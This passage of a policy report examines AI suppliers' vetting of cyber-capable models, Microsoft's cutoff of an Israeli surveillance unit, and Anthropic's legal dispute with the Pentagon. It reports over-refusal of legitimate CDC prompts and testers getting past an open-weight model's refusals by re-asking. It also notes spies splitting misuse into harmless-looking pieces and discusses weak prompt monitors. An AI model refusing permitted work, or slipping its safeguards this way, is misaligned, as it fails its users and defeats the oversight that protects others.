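The original list favoured large companies. A small hospital could not scan its own systems with Mythos Preview in April, although it benefited when Microsoft or the Linux developers fixed software it used. The list was a reasonable start, because a fix to Linux protects far more people than a fix to one hospital's website.

The October programme addresses much of the complaint, since an open-source maintainer can now apply as an individual and may get a decision within two days. But an independent researcher still can't get the tier for writing exploits, and a new firm may have trouble proving that it qualifies. Red Team applications were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

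Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's vetting with the checks banks make on their customers. Helton objects that banks look for departures from a customer's usual behaviour, whereas Anthropic's programme flags potentially malicious actions, which security testers also carry out as part of their job. Anthropic acknowledges this overlap and warns approved customers to expect that some legitimate requests will still be blocked.

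### Stolen or misused approval

A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, as Microsoft's stolen keys showed. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their keys at least every seven days. A key stolen on its first day would still last for

7 × 24 / 15.4 ≈ 11

attacks as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network, one after another. From 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting such keys for this tier and require logins that are harder to steal through fake websites. Customers of the two higher tiers who use Anthropic's own developer console already have to turn the keys off.

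These measures protect less against a dishonest employee, who has a real login. The limits on users, the background checks and the stored records should reduce that risk. But each newly approved customer adds to it, so admitting more small defenders to make the programme fairer also makes it somewhat less secure.

### Who decides which defenders come first

Anthropic chose which companies could look for security flaws in their own systems before everyone else. JPMorganChase was on the launch list, and most of its competitors were not. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw an approved customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Applications for the highest tier involve the US government, which a power company in another country may not welcome.

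Somebody had to choose quickly who would get access, and Anthropic knew the model best. The developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. The case for letting Anthropic choose is strongest for the first few weeks. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work. Such a body could at least publish its criteria and hear appeals from people a supplier had turned away.

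### How long the lead lasts

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also tested in April, had hacking skills similar to those of Mythos Preview. A supplier that restricts its model may therefore gain little time unless its rivals restrict theirs too.

Downloadable models took longer to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the best of them in mid-2026, matched models that suppliers had released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the new gap also applied to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an unusually large jump.

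A lag of a few months matters because models' hacking skills are improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the leading models could. Its safeguards would also be little obstacle. When one downloadable model refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers just asked again.

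Defenders have used some of the time to fix flaws. By November, large companies were fixing hundreds in single updates, and the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws.

Three weeks later the UK National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access. They exploited familiar weaknesses, so they did not need a model like Mythos. Restricting the strongest models could not have prevented those attacks, though it may protect targets that weaker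 models cannot break into.

The lead also helps only those who install the patches. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and a strong model makes it easier for them to write an exploit. An organisation that waits months to update may therefore be in more danger than it was before anyone found the flaw.

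## Disputes with government customers over surveillance and weapons

Governments are hard to supervise as customers because they can keep their work secret and punish a supplier that refuses a request. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after journalists reported what the unit was doing with them. Five months later, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US defence department could use Claude, and the US government declared the company a risk to national security.

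### Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's eavesdropping agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The system had been running since 2022 and took in calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said it had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes.

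Leaked files showed about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in Microsoft's Dutch data centres, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio. Not all of it need have been phone calls. But someone who listened to that much audio for 2,000 hours a year would need

200,000,000 / 2,000 = 100,000 years.

A collection of this size is therefore useful mainly to an agency with software that can search it.

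Microsoft forbids customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 it announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It began another review after the Guardian's article. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry.

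### What Microsoft could see

Smith said that Microsoft had not read the ministry's files. Its reviewers looked at the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These showed that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands. This supported parts of the Guardian's report.

Such records show how much a customer stores and which services it pays for, but not what the files contain. A defence ministry could fill thousands of terabytes with satellite images or backups. The volume gave Microsoft a reason to ask questions, but the company would have had to rely on the ministry's answers.

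The journalists had obtained leaked documents and had sources in both Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Smith acknowledged that some of these sources had information Microsoft could not get, partly because it had promised its customers privacy. The obstacle he described was a promise rather than a technical barrier. Suppliers have good reason to make such a promise, since hospitals and competing companies would not store their files with a supplier that read them.

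Still, Microsoft could have learned more without opening the unit's files, because a supplier can ask its own staff what a customer is building. According to the Guardian, Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit on the security of its cloud storage. Microsoft's second review did look through its employees' messages.

The Israeli military said in August that Microsoft "is not and has not been working" with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records. The military also said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After Microsoft disabled the services, an Israeli official told reporters that the decision had not damaged the military's capabilities.

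That may well be true, because the unit had apparently moved the recordings by then. The Guardian reported that the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put the data in Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military commented on this. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article, and it could not delete the recordings or keep another supplier from hosting them. The ministry remained a Microsoft customer for other services, including cybersecurity.

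### Anthropic's contract and the demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute is unusually well documented because the company sued. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the facts in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms for Pentagon work allowed uses that Anthropic forbids ordinary customers, such as offensive hacking and some intelligence collection. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. The Pentagon knew about these limits when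 it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

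Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats contradict each other, as Lin pointed out, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

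Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

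The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing that "we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day.

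### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had used two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court (three judges) |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First decision | 26 March: Lin blocks the measures for the time being | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
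| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on almost every claim | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

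The technical case against Anthropic had also weakened. Michael had warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

Lin's order left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else. Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the order also left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are protected speech. The ruling therefore protects a supplier that criticises the government, but gives it no clear right to limit how the government uses its technology.

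Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority of the Washington court, by contrast, found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Differences between the laws may explain part of this, since the 2018 Act covers risks from "any person", not only from an adversary. But the judges also disagreed with Lin about the government's motives, and the wording of the Act cannot explain that disagreement.

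Judge Karen Henderson dissented over how the 2018 Act defines a supply chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's words suggested it had other threats in mind. The technology trade group CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what could get them excluded. CCIA's members sell to the government, so they have a stake in a narrower reading of the Act.

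### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

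In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the government, but three is a small number to base a forecast on.

In California, the government had appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Observers also expected the government to challenge the August ruling.

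So only one of the two designations stood in early December. In April, after the first two decisions, MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its contracts, and that its contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. Other agencies, it said, could keep buying Claude. The later rulings left this division largely unchanged.

### Is Claude reliable enough for weapons?

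Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. An invented example shows how quickly small error rates matter. Suppose an armed drone watches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It recognises 99% of the military vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military. It will then attack

100 × 0.99 = 99 military vehicles, and

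9,900 × 0.01 = 99 civilian ones.

Half of the system's targets would be civilian, even though it classified 99% of the vehicles correctly. A person who checked each target could prevent some of the attacks on civilians, if there was enough time to check.

The Pentagon could answer that soldiers also misidentify targets, and that it can test Claude against them. This is a fair reply, but it needs evidence, and Anthropic knows a good deal about how its model fails. The reliability argument is also temporary, because Anthropic would need another reason to refuse if a later Claude made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

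### Can lawful surveillance still be wrong?

Anthropic's main argument against mass surveillance was that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible", and that lawmakers had not foreseen this when they wrote the existing rules. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to read such records themselves, they could follow only a few people closely. A model could go through everyone's records and work out who attends which church or meets which journalist. The case depends less on errors, though Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

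The phrase "all lawful uses" also protects people less than it may seem to. The Pentagon's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to challenge those decisions in court.

As with face recognition, greater accuracy would not remove this objection. But the objection is also a political judgement, on which a software company has no special expertise.

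### The government's case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth's main argument was that a supplier should not be able to forbid a military use that the law allows, because that decision belongs to people whom voters can remove. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which makes the laws that limit the military, but they did not elect Amodei.

The second argument was practical. According to Reuters, the appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an important operation. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but a model can refuse a request on its own, and a refusal during a battle could get people killed even if Anthropic had acted in good faith. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude,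 which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests bad faith.

Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander under attack may not have time for a phone call. A flat ban would be easier to work with, because the commander would know in advance to use a different system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits and this offer.

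The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that tries to direct a military operation, but weaker against one that says beforehand that it won't sell its product for certain purposes. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and Hegseth himself said the Pentagon had many to choose from. The government's complaint would carry more weight if every company with a strong model set the same limits, because elected leaders could then be unable to buy something the law permits.

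Even so, the argument only justifies the Pentagon moving its own business to another supplier, not requiring an engine maker with a Pentagon contract to stop using Claude for its payroll.

### The terms that governments get now

Anthropic's usual bans on weapons work and surveillance would rule out many military uses, and the policy mentions "battlefield management". But Anthropic may agree on different limits with "certain governmental customers" to suit their public mission and legal powers. It must first judge that the agreed restrictions and safeguards are enough to prevent the harms the policy addresses.

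This clause gives Anthropic broad discretion. It does not specify which limits are non-negotiable, and it does not include the two that the company defended against the Pentagon. Readers of the policy therefore cannot tell what a particular agency may do with Claude. The exceptions may be large, since the earlier Pentagon terms permitted offensive hacking.

OpenAI requires prior approval for national security work. In October 2024 it published principles for that work under the headings of democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability, but they are too general to show whether OpenAI would approve a particular project.

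OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that its deal with the Pentagon rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and it defines the limit on weapons by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so that a later change would not loosen the limits.

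Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly over who sets the standard. Anthropic wanted limits that applied even to lawful uses. OpenAI tied its weapons limit to the government's own rules, which the Pentagon could accept more easily. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, but a limit that repeats existing rules does add little as long as the government obeys them.

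### Enforcing limits on systems the supplier cannot watch

Anthropic cannot block a request or close an account on Claude Gov, as a supplier can on its ordinary service. According to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot stop an answer. The two limits were only promises in a contract. Microsoft at least had its own records of the ministry's storage and its use of AI services.

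A supplier could enforce a limit without monitoring the customer by training the model to refuse. But a model often can't tell from a pile of messages whether the people who wrote them are American or whether a judge has approved the search. An agency could also divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, as the spies who misused Claude did in 2025. Trained refusals would create the operational risk that worried the appeals court. The supplier would at least have to tell the Pentagon about the refusals so that the Pentagon could test for them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before they use it.

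For weapons, the government can enforce the limit outside the model. A drone's firing circuit could require a signal from a human operator, whatever Claude recommends. Anthropic's policy already calls for this kind of independent control on machines that could injure people. The supplier would still have to trust the military to install the circuit and leave it switched on.

Surveillance has no such switch, so someone has to check the records. A contract could have an auditor with a security clearance read a sample of the prompts and tell the supplier only whether the agency had kept to the terms. Claude Gov's risk scores could help the auditor choose which prompts to read. But if the agency appoints the auditor, it is largely supervising itself. An inspector who reports to Congress would be more independent.

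OpenAI says it took a different approach. It provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards there and keeps employees with security clearances involved. This should let it notice more than Anthropic could. But secrecy rules may prevent those employees from telling the public, or even most of their colleagues, what they have seen.

A supplier that discovers a breach has few ways to respond. It could sue, but the government may argue that a trial would reveal secrets. It can't switch off a model already installed. It can refuse to supply the next one, which is a real threat when new models quickly overtake old ones. But the agency could keep using the old model in the meantime.

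That leaves leaks like the ones that exposed Unit 8200. A supplier cannot count on them, because people who reveal classified work can go to prison. Leaks may also come late, and the unit's system had been running for about three years before the Guardian published its article.
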